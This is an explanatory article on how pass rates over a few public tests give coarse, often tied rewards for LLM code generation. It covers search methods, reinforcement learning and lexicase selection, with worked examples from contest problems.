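# Why pass rates on a few public tests are poor rewards for LLM code generation, and how they distort search

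## How generated programs are tested, scored and searched

Large language models (LLMs) can write a computer program from a plain-language description, but on hard problems the first attempt is often wrong. Many systems therefore generate several programs, run each one on a few examples with known answers, and use the results to decide what to do next. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of examples on which a program gives the right output. Developers also use such scores to train models. The pass rate takes little computation and no human judgement, but it rests on very few examples. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Let's Revise Step-by-Step* that it is often either 0% or 100%.

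Most research on the subject uses programming contest problems. Each has a written statement, one or more worked examples, and hidden tests that the organisers run on every submission.

### A small contest problem

"Kth Term", from the Panasonic Programming Contest 2020, is about as small as such problems get. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, hosts a copy of it. The statement lists 32 numbers:

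| Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 5 |
| 9–16 | 2, 2, 1, 5, 1, 2, 1, 14 |
| 17–24 | 1, 5, 1, 5, 2, 2, 1, 15 |
| 25–32 | 2, 2, 5, 4, 1, 4, 1, 51 |

The program reads a position from 1 to 32 and must print the number at that position. The statement gives two examples, input 6 with output 2 and input 27 with output 5. These are the public tests, which a system may run while it searches for a program. The final program counts as correct if it passes the private tests, a larger hidden suite. "Kth Term" has only 32 legal inputs, so a private suite could cover all of them, and the table below assumes one that does. Each row is a candidate, one complete generated program.

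| Candidate | Output for 6 | Output for 27 | Public tests passed | Private tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 2 | 5 | 2 of 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Reads one position too far | 1 | 4 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 32 |
| Always prints 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 2 | 9 of 32 |
| Correct, but with 51 mistyped as 15 | 2 | 5 | 2 of 2 | 31 of 32 |

The candidate with the typing error is pseudo-correct: it passes every public test and fails at least one private test.

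Few programming problems can be tested exhaustively. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a problem called "Backspace", in which the program must decide whether a person could produce one string by typing another and sometimes pressing backspace instead of a letter. The strings can be up to 100,000 characters long. The public example contains four pairs of short strings, while the hidden suite has more than a hundred tests with much longer and harder inputs.

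### Pass rate, binary reward and pass@k

If a system runs a candidate on K tests, the pass rate is

r = (tests passed) / K

and its possible values are 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1. With the two public tests of "Kth Term" there are three possible values: 0, 0.5 and 1. The binary reward is 1 if the candidate passes every test and 0 otherwise. The program that always prints 2 has a public pass rate of 0.5 and a binary reward of 0. Lyu and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, call a program correct only if it passes all the public and all the private tests. A system that maximises the public pass rate is therefore optimising a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the real goal.

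Pass rate and binary reward describe one program. To compare whole systems, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to estimate it. For each problem they drew n programs, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and computed

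pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The denominator counts every possible set of k programs from the n. The numerator counts the sets that contain no correct program. With 10 programs of which 2 are correct, and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252 and pass@5 is about 0.78. The result for a benchmark is the average over its problems. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.67 for the same counts, because it treats the draws as if the same program could come up twice. Chen and colleagues showed that this simpler estimate is biased; on average it comes out too low.

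Pass@k also assumes a perfect judge, one who always recognises a correct program if any of the k samples is correct. Chen and colleagues' best model solved 37.7% of 164 problems with a single sample each. With 100 samples per problem and a judge with access to the tests, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead submitted the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, they solved 44.5%. Much of the benefit of sampling more programs depends on how well a system can choose among them, and systems usually choose by the public tests.

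### How many tests there are

Public tests normally come from the problem statement, which has room for only a few examples to illustrate the task for human contestants. Lyu and colleagues used two benchmarks with 2 to 3 public tests per problem: LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems, and TACO, a larger set that draws on several older collections. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2026) reports a median of 3 public and 40 private tests for 131 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025. *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses at most 5 public tests per problem in its experiments on TACO and an older benchmark, APPS.

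Private tests come from more varied sources. For the first versions of the *LiveCodeBench* benchmark, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) directly used the hidden tests that the contest site AtCoder had made available. LeetCode did not release its tests, so for its problems they had an LLM write small programs that generate test inputs. The average was about 17 tests per problem.

Experimenters partly decide which tests are public and which are private. Block and colleagues judged that about three tests can miss many errors, and let their system run a random half of the private tests as well. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) splits the LiveCodeBench tests in half at random, but on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python functions, it keeps only the three checks shown in the prompt. A result obtained with twenty visible tests is weak evidence about a system that has three, even if both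 papers use the same benchmark.

### The number and the text

A test run produces a score, which is either the pass rate or the binary reward, and execution feedback, which is the text of the outputs and error messages. Candidates with the same score can get different feedback. The "Kth Term" candidate that reads one position too far has a public pass rate of 0, and its feedback shows that it printed 1 for input 6 when the expected output was 2. A candidate that subtracts 1 from its input without first converting it from text to an integer also has a pass rate of 0, but its feedback is a Python type error with the number of the faulty line.

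Block and colleagues put the number of example tests passed, followed by a description of the first failure, in one message to the model. For a wrong answer, the description gives the input, the program's output and the expected output; for a crash, it gives the error and the line that raised it. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* limits the text to 2,000 characters and at most two wrong answers.

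A search algorithm needs a number for each candidate program to rank them, while a language model revising a program can read the text feedback. *RethinkMCTS* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2024) stores both at each step of its search, because a single number cannot hold the details a programmer would use to fix the code. The number determines where the search goes next, and the text goes into the prompt when the model reworks its reasoning. The method also records how the program's variables change from one block of code to the next, which gives finer feedback than error messages.

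### Where systems use the score

A system can use the score to filter out samples that fail the public tests, to decide which unfinished branch or program to work on next, and to choose the final answer from the candidates it has collected. Developers can also use the score as the reward when they train a model.

AdverMCTS combines the first three in one system. A candidate enters a shared pool only if it passes all the public tests and any extra tests the system has generated by then. The public pass rate also contributes to the estimated value of each branch. At the end, the system ranks the candidates by public pass rate and uses the generated tests only to break ties.

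Best-of-N sampling is the simplest method that uses the score. The model writes N complete programs independently, and the system runs them all on the public tests and submits one with the highest pass rate. The score affects only this final choice.

Tree search builds a solution in steps and keeps the alternatives in a tree. A step may be a single token (the word fragment in which a model reads and writes), a sentence or two of reasoning, or a whole program. The common version is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeats four phases. In selection, the algorithm walks down from the root and at each node takes the branch with the highest value of a formula such as the one in AdverMCTS:

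Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking step a from node s, P(s, a) is the model's probability for that step, N counts earlier visits, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. In expansion, the model proposes several next steps from the node the walk has reached. In simulation, also called evaluation, the model completes a program from there and the system runs it on the public tests. In backpropagation, the algorithm uses the result to update Q for every step on the path back to the root. The pass rate influences later choices through Q, while the second term favours steps that have high probability under the model and that the search has seldom tried. Each complete generation in the search is called a rollout.

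Local search starts from complete programs and revises them. In the hill-climbing version by Lyu and colleagues, the model drafts several candidates and the algorithm picks one as the current program. The model then writes a set of revisions, with the execution feedback in its prompt, and the algorithm scores them and makes the best one the current program. A genetic algorithm instead selects two earlier candidates by their scores and has the model combine them. Because every candidate in local search is a complete program, a user can stop at any time and take the best one so far, whereas a tree search over unfinished solutions has no program to return until one of its paths reaches the end.

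Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model itself. For each training problem the model generates a group of rollouts, and each rollout receives a reward from the tests. The algorithm then computes the advantage of each rollout, which measures how far its reward lies above or below that of its group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared two common algorithms on groups of 16 rollouts. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO) the advantage of rollout i is

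A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where r_i is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In reinforce leave-one-out (RLOO) the advantage is the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts. Neither algorithm has a separate model that estimates how good a rollout is, so the whole signal comes from differences in reward within the group.

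Developers who have the complete test suites for their training problems can base the reward on all of those tests, not just the public ones. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, however, based the reward on the public tests alone and used the private tests only to measure the result.

### History

Two systems established the practice. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem but could submit only 10. Li and colleagues discarded the programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. Tens of thousands could still remain, so they grouped these by their behaviour on generated inputs and submitted one program from each of the largest groups. AlphaCode ran the tests only after it had finished writing. In 2023, Zhang, Chen and colleagues objected in *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* that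 this requires sampling an enormous number of complete programs. Their method, Planning-Guided Transformer Decoding (PG-TD), uses the tests during writing, in a tree search over tokens. A complete program's reward is its pass rate on the public tests, and a partial program's reward is 0. To judge a partial program, PG-TD has the model complete it and tests the result. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists one advantage of PG-TD as not needing a separately trained model to evaluate programs.

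## Why a pass rate over a few tests is close to a yes-or-no score

A pass rate over two or three tests can take only three or four values, so it cannot put a large number of candidates in order. Scores also tend to be 0 or 1, because a program usually passes all the tests or fails all of them.

### Few tests allow few scores

With m tests, the pass rate has m + 1 possible values. Block and colleagues reported medians of 3 public and 40 private tests per problem for LiveCodeBench, which allow 4 and 41 possible scores. If a search holds five candidates for a problem with three public tests, at least two must tie, however different the programs are.

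Some problems have fewer tests than they appear to. The public example of "Backspace" puts four pairs of strings into one input. A system that compares the whole output with the expected output treats this as a single test, so a program that gets three of the four pairs right scores 0. Here m is 1, and the pass rate equals the binary reward.

The pass rate also ignores which tests a program passed. Three tests can produce eight patterns of passes and failures, but only four scores. In "Kth Term", a program that always prints 5 has the same public pass rate as the one that always prints 2, because each passes one of the two public tests. They pass different tests, and the program that prints 5 is right for only 5 of the 32 legal inputs, compared with 9 for the other.

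### Why the tests tend to agree

Many programming faults affect every input. The "Kth Term" candidate that never converts its input to an integer crashes on all 32 positions. A program that looks up the right number but prints it inside brackets also fails on all of them. The candidate that reads one position too far is right only at the five positions where the next number in the list is the same.

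Other faults affect a whole class of inputs. A slow program can finish in time on every short input but time out on every long one, so it passes all the worked examples and fails all the large private tests. A program is especially likely to get the same result on every public test, because these tests cover the same part of the problem, and a program that can handle one ordinary example can usually handle the others. In the AdverMCTS paper, Li and colleagues describe public tests as simplified sanity checks and hidden tests as a probe of rare corner cases.

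Contest submissions show this pattern on a large scale. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recorded which tests each wrong program failed, then removed every program that failed more than 80% of the tests for its problem. It reports that these were 13% of the total, and that a typical one passes only the public tests and fails almost all the private ones. Such a program has a public score of 1 and a private score close to 0. Human contestants wrote these programs and could try the examples before submitting, so the proportion among LLM programs may well be different.

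The same tables give a rough idea of how many different faults occur in wrong programs for a problem. Luo and colleagues computed each table's rank, which is the largest number of rows, or equivalently columns, none of which is a combination of the others. For example, if the programs that fail one test are exactly those that fail either of two others, and no program fails both of those two, the first test's column is the sum of the other two columns and doesn't add to the rank. After the researchers discarded problems with ranks below 5, most of the rest had ranks below 20 and some came close to 30. A suite of a hundred tests therefore contains much repetition. But a rank of 20 means that at least 20 wrong programs fail in different patterns. Three tests can distinguish at most eight patterns, and a pass rate over three tests can distinguish at most four.

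### A model of the scores

A small probability model illustrates how much each cause contributes. Its parameters are chosen by hand, not fitted to data.

Suppose that each candidate has its own probability p of passing a test. A program that crashes on every input has a p of 0, a correct one has a p of 1, and the program that always prints 2 has a p of 9/32 if the tester picks inputs at random. Suppose also that the values of p across candidates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b). If a and b are both below 1 the distribution is U-shaped, with most candidates near one end or the other. The number of tests passed then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the probability that a random candidate passes exactly k of m tests is

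P(k) = C(m, k) · B(k + a, m − k + b) / B(a, b)

where C(m, k) counts combinations, as in the formula for pass@k, and B is the beta function, a standard function that here makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, candidates pass 20% of tests on average, but few are near that average. About 53% have p below 0.01, and about 3% have p above 0.99.

The shares of candidates at the two end scores, all tests passed or all failed, can be calculated one test at a time without the beta function. After any number of tests, the probability that a candidate passes the next one is (a + passes so far) / (a + b + tests so far). For the first test this is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the candidate passes, the probability for the second test rises to 1.1/1.5, or 0.73, and after two passes the probability for the third is 2.1/2.5, or 0.84. Multiplying the three gives 0.123, the share of candidates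 that pass all three tests. The same calculation for failures gives 0.8 × 0.933 × 0.96, or 0.717, the share that fail all three. The second and third tests therefore mostly repeat the result of the first.

The table compares this with three independent tests that every candidate passes with the same probability of 0.2.

| Score on three tests | Correlated tests | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
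| 0 | 0.717 | 0.512 |
| 1/3 | 0.090 | 0.384 |
| 2/3 | 0.070 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.123 | 0.008 |
| Share of candidates at 0 or 1 | 84% | 52% |
| Chance that two random candidates tie | 54% | 42% |

The last row is the sum of the squared probabilities, since two candidates tie if both score 0, both score 1/3, and so on. With independent tests, half of the candidates score 0 or 1 because there are few tests and the average program is poor. Correlation between tests raises the share to 84%. Two candidates then both score 0 in 51% of draws, which accounts for nearly all the ties. Three random candidates all have the same score 37% of the time.

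A better language model would not remove the ties. If we swap a and b, the average candidate passes 80% of tests, 72% of candidates score 1, and 12% score 0. The chance of a tie is still 54%, but most ties are now between programs that pass every test.

The result depends on how strongly the tests agree. With a = 0.4 and b = 1.6, the mean is still 0.2, but the distribution has no second peak near 1, and 68% of candidates pass either none of the tests or all of them. If every value of p is equally likely (a = b = 1), each of the four scores has a probability of 0.25, and two candidates tie a quarter of the time. The 84% therefore follows from assuming that most programs fail or pass almost all tests.

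The model assumes that all tests are equally hard, but in real searches they differ. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 37% over 261,566 LLM-written tests, but the tests fell mostly into two groups, one that the majority of programs passed and one that the majority failed. Part of that split may come from easy and hard problems, or from tests with wrong expected outputs. A test that 90% of candidates pass gives two random candidates the same result 82% of the time. A suite with two very easy tests and one very hard one would put most candidates at 2/3, so candidates can often tie even when their scores are in the middle.

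The model also treats candidates as unrelated, but they come from the same language model and are often revisions of one another. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, plotted the failure patterns of wrong programs and found that the patterns clustered tightly for programs written by LLMs but were widely scattered for programs written by humans. Programs that share a mistake fail the same tests, so real candidates for one problem probably tie more often than random draws from a distribution would.

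### Thirty tests of the same kind

If the number of tests in the model rises from 3 to 30, with a and b unchanged, the number of possible scores rises from 4 to 31. The share of candidates that score 0 falls only from 72% to 57%, while the share that pass every test falls from 12% to about 5%. So the extra tests lower the scores of about three in five of the candidates that had passed everything, but raise only about one in five of those that had scored 0. Two random candidates still tie 33% of the time, nearly always at 0.

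For large m, the share of candidates scoring 0 shrinks in proportion to m^(−a), and the share scoring 1 in proportion to m^(−b). With a = 0.1, halving the number at 0 takes about a thousand times as many tests. With b = 0.4, halving the number at 1 takes about six times as many. The share at 0 shrinks more slowly because a candidate that crashes on every input fails however many tests are added, whereas extra tests can expose a rare fault in a candidate that had passed every earlier one.

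A beta distribution gives no candidate a p of exactly 1, so in the model the share of candidates that pass every test shrinks towards zero as tests accumulate. This needs correcting for real populations, which include correct programs. Those programs pass every valid test, so the share would level off at the proportion of candidates that are correct.

Ma and colleagues express the same diminishing return as an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be worth as much as n correlated ones:

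n_eff ≈ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the results of two tests. In the beta-binomial model, ρ equals 1/(a + b + 1), which is 2/3 for the values above. Three tests then count as about 1.3 independent tests, and thirty count as about 1.5. No number of tests can count as more than 1.5.

From this formula they concluded that as random tests are added, the share of wrong programs caught levels off below 100%. Their experiments agreed. They collected 1,840 recent contest problems, with an average of about 37 incorrect submissions each, and ran the submissions on randomly generated inputs. The detection rate rose quickly, then flattened out below 100%. However, the derivation is approximate, and correlation between tests does not by itself keep the detection rate below 100%. In the beta-binomial model the tests are strongly correlated, yet the share of candidates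 that escape detection keeps falling, though very slowly. The detection rate stays below 100% only if there are wrong programs that inputs of the given kind never expose.

### How many bits the score carries

Entropy measures how much a result can reveal, in bits. For scores with probabilities P(0) to P(m) it is

H = −Σ P(k) · log₂ P(k)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the most any yes-or-no answer can have. A score that almost always takes the same value has an entropy close to 0, because it is easy to guess. The pass rate over m tests has an entropy of at most log₂(m + 1) bits, which it reaches when all m + 1 possible scores are equally likely.

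A pass rate over three tests carries at most 2 bits. In the correlated example it carries 1.3 bits, a little more than the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no score. The binary reward for the same candidates carries 0.54 bits, since 88% of them get a 0. The pass rate is still better, mainly because it separates programs that pass some tests from those that pass none. Recording which tests each candidate passed would add only about a quarter of a bit.

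These amounts are small compared with what a search needs. Eight candidates can be ranked in 40,320 ways, so picking out one ranking takes 15.3 bits if all are equally likely. Eight scores of 1.3 bits each supply at most 10.4 bits, so the pass rate cannot put the eight in order, even if every test is valid and every score reflects the quality of the program.

Entropy is only an upper limit on how much information a score gives about a program's quality, because part of the variation in scores can be luck. The independent tests in the table have an entropy of 1.4 bits, slightly more than the correlated ones, but every candidate in that example has the same p, so the differences in score are entirely luck. With thirty correlated tests, the entropy is about 3 bits out of a possible 5.

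### What researchers have measured

Several research groups report that different candidates often get the same public score. Lyu and colleagues trained a separate model to rank candidates partly because a pass rate over 2 to 3 tests is often 0% or 100%. Li and colleagues allowed up to five public tests in AdverMCTS and still called identical public scores common. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026), which describes a search by several cooperating models, notes that all solutions that pass the public tests receive a reward of 1, so the reward cannot show which of them is more robust.

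None of these papers reports how many generated programs passed none, some or all of the public tests, and no such figures appear to have been published for any standard benchmark. The statement by Lyu and colleagues is credible because they ran such a search and the statement fits the arithmetic, but "often" could mean 60% of candidates or 95%. The 84% in the model cannot replace the missing figure.

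Li and colleagues, who developed AlphaCode, recorded what share of samples from each of five models passed every example test. The average was between 0.39% and 0.76% over all problems, depending on the model, and between 1.0% and 1.5% on the problems that a model eventually solved. Even at 1.5%, two random samples for the same problem have the same binary reward about 97% of the time. The researchers did not report how many of the failing samples passed some of the tests, so it is unknown how common partial pass rates were. The figures also date from 2022, and newer models pass far more often.

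Partial scores are common on larger test suites, which are better documented. AdverMCTS reports both the average pass rate on the hidden tests and the share of programs that passed all of them. With one attempt at each of 300 APPS problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, passed 45.6% of the hidden tests on average, and 25.7% of its programs passed every test. If every program had scored 0 or 1, the two percentages would be equal. The 19.9-point gap must come from partial scores, and since each of these is less than 1, more than 19.9% of the programs must have one. The wrong programs, those that failed at least one hidden test, passed about 27% of the hidden tests on average. On TACO, the two percentages were 42.4% and 21.0%, and the wrong programs again passed about 27%.

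The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues' study of pass-rate rewards during GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They found that correlation between tests did not push the scores to 0 and 1 when the full training suite was run. 47.2% of the programs scored strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of the groups contained three or more different scores. These figures leave out groups in which all 16 programs had the same reward, so the share of partial scores among all programs was probably lower. They still show that pass rates are not inherently close to binary. The collapse that Lyu and colleagues describe occurs with suites of two or three easy tests, and developers who can run the full suite during training largely avoid it.

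## What equal scores hide about wrong programs

Two wrong programs can have the same pass rate even if one needs a small correction and the other needs a new algorithm. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the 0-1 knapsack problem. A bag can carry a limited weight, and every item has a weight and a value. The program must print the highest total value of items the bag can carry, using each item at most once.

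### Two wrong knapsack programs

Program A sorts the items by value per unit of weight, then takes each item in that order if it still fits. This greedy method is fast, but an early choice can leave no room for a better combination. Program B uses dynamic programming, which finds the best value for every smaller capacity and builds the full answer from those results.

```
best = [0] * (W + 1)
for w, v in items:
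    for c in range(w, W + 1):
        best[c] = max(best[c], best[c - w] + v)
print(best[W])
```

W is the capacity, and `best[c]` is the highest value so far for a bag of capacity c. The inner loop counts up when it should count down from W, so `best[c - w]` may already include the current item, and the program can use that item again. With an item of weight 3 and value 6, it sets `best[3]` to 6, then adds the same item to that result when c reaches 6.

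The table gives the output of both programs on two invented public tests. Each pair is an item's weight and value.

| Test | Capacity | Items | Correct | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | (4,9), (3,6), (3,5) | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | (6,13), (5,10), (5,9) | 19 | 13 | 20 |

On test 1, A takes the item worth 9 and has no room for another, but the best choice is the two items of weight 3. B takes the item worth 6 twice. Both programs score 0 out of 2. A programmer can fix B by changing one line, but has to replace the whole method in A.

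Say we add a third test with capacity 4 and items (2,5) and (2,3). Both items fit, so the correct answer is 8. A prints 8, but B takes the better item twice and prints 10. A now leads 1/3 to 0/3, even though it needs more work than B. A system that picked randomly between the tied programs would have kept B half the time, but one that follows the new score never keeps it.

*Designing Better Fitness Functions for Automated Program Repair* (Fast et al., 2010) describes a similar case, in which fixing a bug takes two new function calls, one to acquire a lock and one to release it. A program with only the first call is halfway to a repair, but it probably scores no higher than the original. It may score lower, because a lock that is never released can freeze the program.

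### Closeness as the share of private tests passed

The obvious measure of closeness is the share of private tests that a program passes. Researchers can compute it exactly, and a correct program always gets 100%. It measures how often the program is right as it stands, which matters to anyone who has to use the program unchanged, but not how much work remains to correct it.

The result also depends on which inputs the testers chose. A passes every test in which the bag has room for all the items, but B fails such a test if a second copy of some item would also fit. If 70% of the private tests were of this second kind, A would pass at least 70% of the suite and B at most 30%. If instead every item in every test weighed more than half the capacity, B could never use an item twice and would pass every test, while A would fail some.

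In their study of pass-rate rewards, Li and colleagues give an example from training data. The problem asks, for each cell of a grid, for the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each cell. Its numbers grew so large that it eventually ran out of time, but it still passed 84% of the tests. Another program had a logical error and a lower pass rate, but the researchers considered it the more helpful starting point. In 116 of 318 problems, a fundamentally wrong program had a higher pass rate than any near miss.

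### Closeness as edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and similar changes that turn one text into another. It ranks the knapsack programs sensibly, since B differs from a correct program in one line. But most problems have many correct solutions. A recursive knapsack program with different variable names could be correct and share almost no lines with the loop above, so its distance from that one solution would be large.

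Fast and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the distance to the nearest of several correct programs. They worked on automated program repair, in which a system makes small edits to existing software. For one bug in a web server, they had 14 known repairs. The distance counted insertions, deletions and moves in the program's syntax tree, but edits with no useful effect counted a tenth as much as others. Without that adjustment, adding one of two necessary calls along with three lines that do nothing would make a program seem further from a repair than the original.

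They then compared this distance with the test scores of 1,772 variants of the server. The usual score, a weighted count of passed tests, had a correlation of 0.04 with distance, compared with 0.01 for random numbers and 1 for a perfect score. Choosing better weights for the tests raised the correlation to 0.43. A score that also used facts recorded during execution, such as whether a branch condition was true, reached 0.65. In a separate experiment, most variants that were only two edits from a repair scored zero on the weighted count. These results come from a single program with random edits, so the exact correlations may not carry over to LLM revisions.

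A short edit can also be hard to find. The "Kth Term" program with 51 mistyped as 15 is two digits away from correct, but it passes both public tests, so the execution feedback doesn't reveal the error. And a system can't compute a program's distance to a correct one during a search, because it doesn't have a correct one yet.

Li and colleagues used an LLM judge instead of edit counts. The judge compared each wrong program with a correct solution, classified whether both used the same core algorithm, and estimated whether the correction would be a small patch, moderate changes or a rewrite. Its instructions gave greedy versus dynamic programming as an example of different algorithms, so it would probably have separated A from B. However, the labels depended on the judge and the wording of the instructions. In the main analysis, 318 of 392 problems had both near misses and fundamentally wrong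 programs. Changing the instructions or the judge reduced this number to between 195 and 270. Some of the new instructions were deliberately stricter, but a different judge with the original instructions also found only 212 such problems.

### Closeness as revision distance

Lyu and colleagues defined a wrong program's closeness to a correct one as its revision distance, the smallest number of revision steps in which a language model can correct it. To estimate this distance, they asked a model for three revisions of a wrong program, with the feedback from the public tests in the prompt. They then asked for three revisions of each program that was still wrong, and continued to a depth of five. If no revision succeeds before the last layer, the resulting tree contains 364 programs.

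They labelled the tree from the bottom up, using all the public and private tests to decide which programs were correct. The distance γ of a program a is

- γ(a) = 0 if a is correct
- γ(a) = ∞ if a is wrong and has no revisions in the tree
- γ(a) = 1 + the smallest γ among the revisions of a, in all other cases

Suppose one of B's three revisions fixes B by reversing its loop, so B has a distance of 1. Suppose also that two of A's revisions only change the sorting order, while the third switches to dynamic programming but makes the same mistake as B. If the next revision corrects the loop, A has a distance of 2. The measure ranks B above A and rewards the step from A to B, even though that step would lower the pass rate on the three tests from 1/3 to 0.

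This distance depends on the model that does the revising. The knapsack problem is in most algorithms textbooks, so a strong model might replace the greedy program with a correct one in a single step, and A and B would then both have a distance of 1. A perfect reviser would give every wrong program a distance of 1, making the measure no finer than a binary reward. If the model couldn't solve the problem at all, every wrong program would have an infinite distance. Lyu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, both to build the trees and to run most of their searches. This is sensible because the distances used in a search should reflect what the model running it can correct. The dependence seems only partial, because a ranking model trained on these distances also helped when GPT-4o wrote the revisions.

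The labels also depend partly on chance. If each revision of B had a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of three is correct would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B would then have a distance of 1 in about half of all trees and a larger distance in the rest. The minimum also doesn't reflect how many revisions succeed. A program with three correct revisions has the same distance as a program with only one, though the first is a safer choice for a search with few attempts left. Every wrong program in the bottom layer has an infinite distance because the tree stops there, so B could have a distance of 1 near the top of a tree and an infinite distance at the bottom.

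### Equal scores from different tests

Programs that pass some of the tests can also tie. Suppose the public tests are instead the following three, starting with the one that A passed above.

| Test | Capacity | Items | Correct | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | (2,5), (2,3) | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | (3,6), (5,8) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | (3,7), (4,6) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Program A fails when a heavier item is worth more than the one with the best value-to-weight ratio, and program B fails when an item fits twice. The individual test results distinguish these faults, but both programs pass two of the three tests and so have the same pass rate.

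*Behavioral Program Synthesis*, a work on genetic programming, describes this loss as an evaluation bottleneck. Genetic programming evolves a population of programs by repeatedly selecting parents and changing or combining them. If the system adds up the test results before selection, programs that pass different tests can get the same score, and the population can lose its variety too early. Krawiec and Liskowski, in *Automatic Derivation of Search Objectives*, give the example of a circuit with 64 possible tests, which allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns of results but only 65 scores. Adding up the results of the three correlated tests in the beta-binomial model lost only about a quarter of a bit of information.

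### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection is a way to choose parents without adding up the results. Researchers in genetic programming developed it in the 2010s for programs that have to pass a set of tests. To choose one parent, the algorithm

1. puts the tests in random order;
2. keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first test;
3. repeats this with the next test until one candidate remains or the tests run out, in which case it picks one of the remaining candidates at random.

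Lexicase selection uses a new random order of tests for each parent. *Particularity* (2023) explains that each choice therefore gives priority to a single test, which may differ the next time. This favours specialists, programs that do well on certain tests even if their total score is poor.

Suppose a population contains nine greedy programs with the same results as A, and one copy of B. All ten have a pass rate of 2/3 on tests 3, 4 and 5, so a random choice among them selects B one time in ten. Lexicase selection chooses B whenever test 4 comes before test 3, which happens half the time. Test 5 has no influence because every program passes it.

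Lexicase selection can keep B even when its total is lower. If the suite contained a near copy of test 3, the greedy programs would score 3/4 and B 2/4. Ranking by total score would never select B, but lexicase selection would still choose it one time in three, when test 4 comes before both tests that B fails. The example also shows a limitation of lexicase selection, which gives more influence to kinds of input that have many similar tests.

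The usual alternative is tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and keeps the one with the best total score. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports that lexicase selection outperformed it on PSB1 and PSB2, two standard sets of programming problems for genetic programming. The advantage is less clear in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025), tournament selection performed about as well as a version of lexicase selection for numerical errors, and ran considerably faster, when each generation used only a random 10% of the training data. The changing sample also increased the variety of the population under tournament selection. Different programs can win in different generations, so selecting by total score does less harm.

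### Lexicase selection with LLM-written programs

*Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues, 2025) tries lexicase selection in a system called SEIDR. An LLM drafts several programs, describes what is wrong with each, and writes revisions. The system then selects which programs to revise next. The comparison method sorted all the candidates by average test score and kept the best, rather than running a true tournament.

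The researchers used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3-8B on the 25 problems of PSB2 and the 164 short functions of HumanEval. During the search, SEIDR ran 50 tests per problem on PSB2 and about seven on HumanEval. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 100 generated programs, averaged over six runs.

| Benchmark | Model | Language | Average score | Lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSB2 | GPT-3.5 | Python | 53.2 | 56.8 |
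| PSB2 | GPT-3.5 | C++ | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| PSB2 | Llama 3-8B | Python | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| PSB2 | Llama 3-8B | C++ | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | Python | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | C++ | 69.6 | 73.6 |
| HumanEval | Llama 3-8B | Python | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| HumanEval | Llama 3-8B | C++ | 80.0 | 84.2 |

Lexicase selection did better in six of the eight settings, but Grishina and colleagues concluded that neither method was the clear winner. Most of the differences are small compared with random variation. For Llama 3-8B on the Python version of HumanEval, the lexicase runs were already 2.2 points ahead on the first program, before any selection. The clearest improvements were for GPT-3.5 in C++. Even there, the number of programs kept at a time could matter more than the selection method. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 solved 78.5% of the C++ problems with ranking by average score when SEIDR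 kept one program at a time instead of two.

The researchers also tracked the best test score during the search. When a revision eventually solved a problem, the score had usually jumped straight from 0 to 1. The earlier candidates had passed no tests, so the selection method had no differences in test results to use. The researchers attributed most of the success to the LLM and the debugging prompts. Newer models may produce more partly correct programs, which would give lexicase selection more differences to use.

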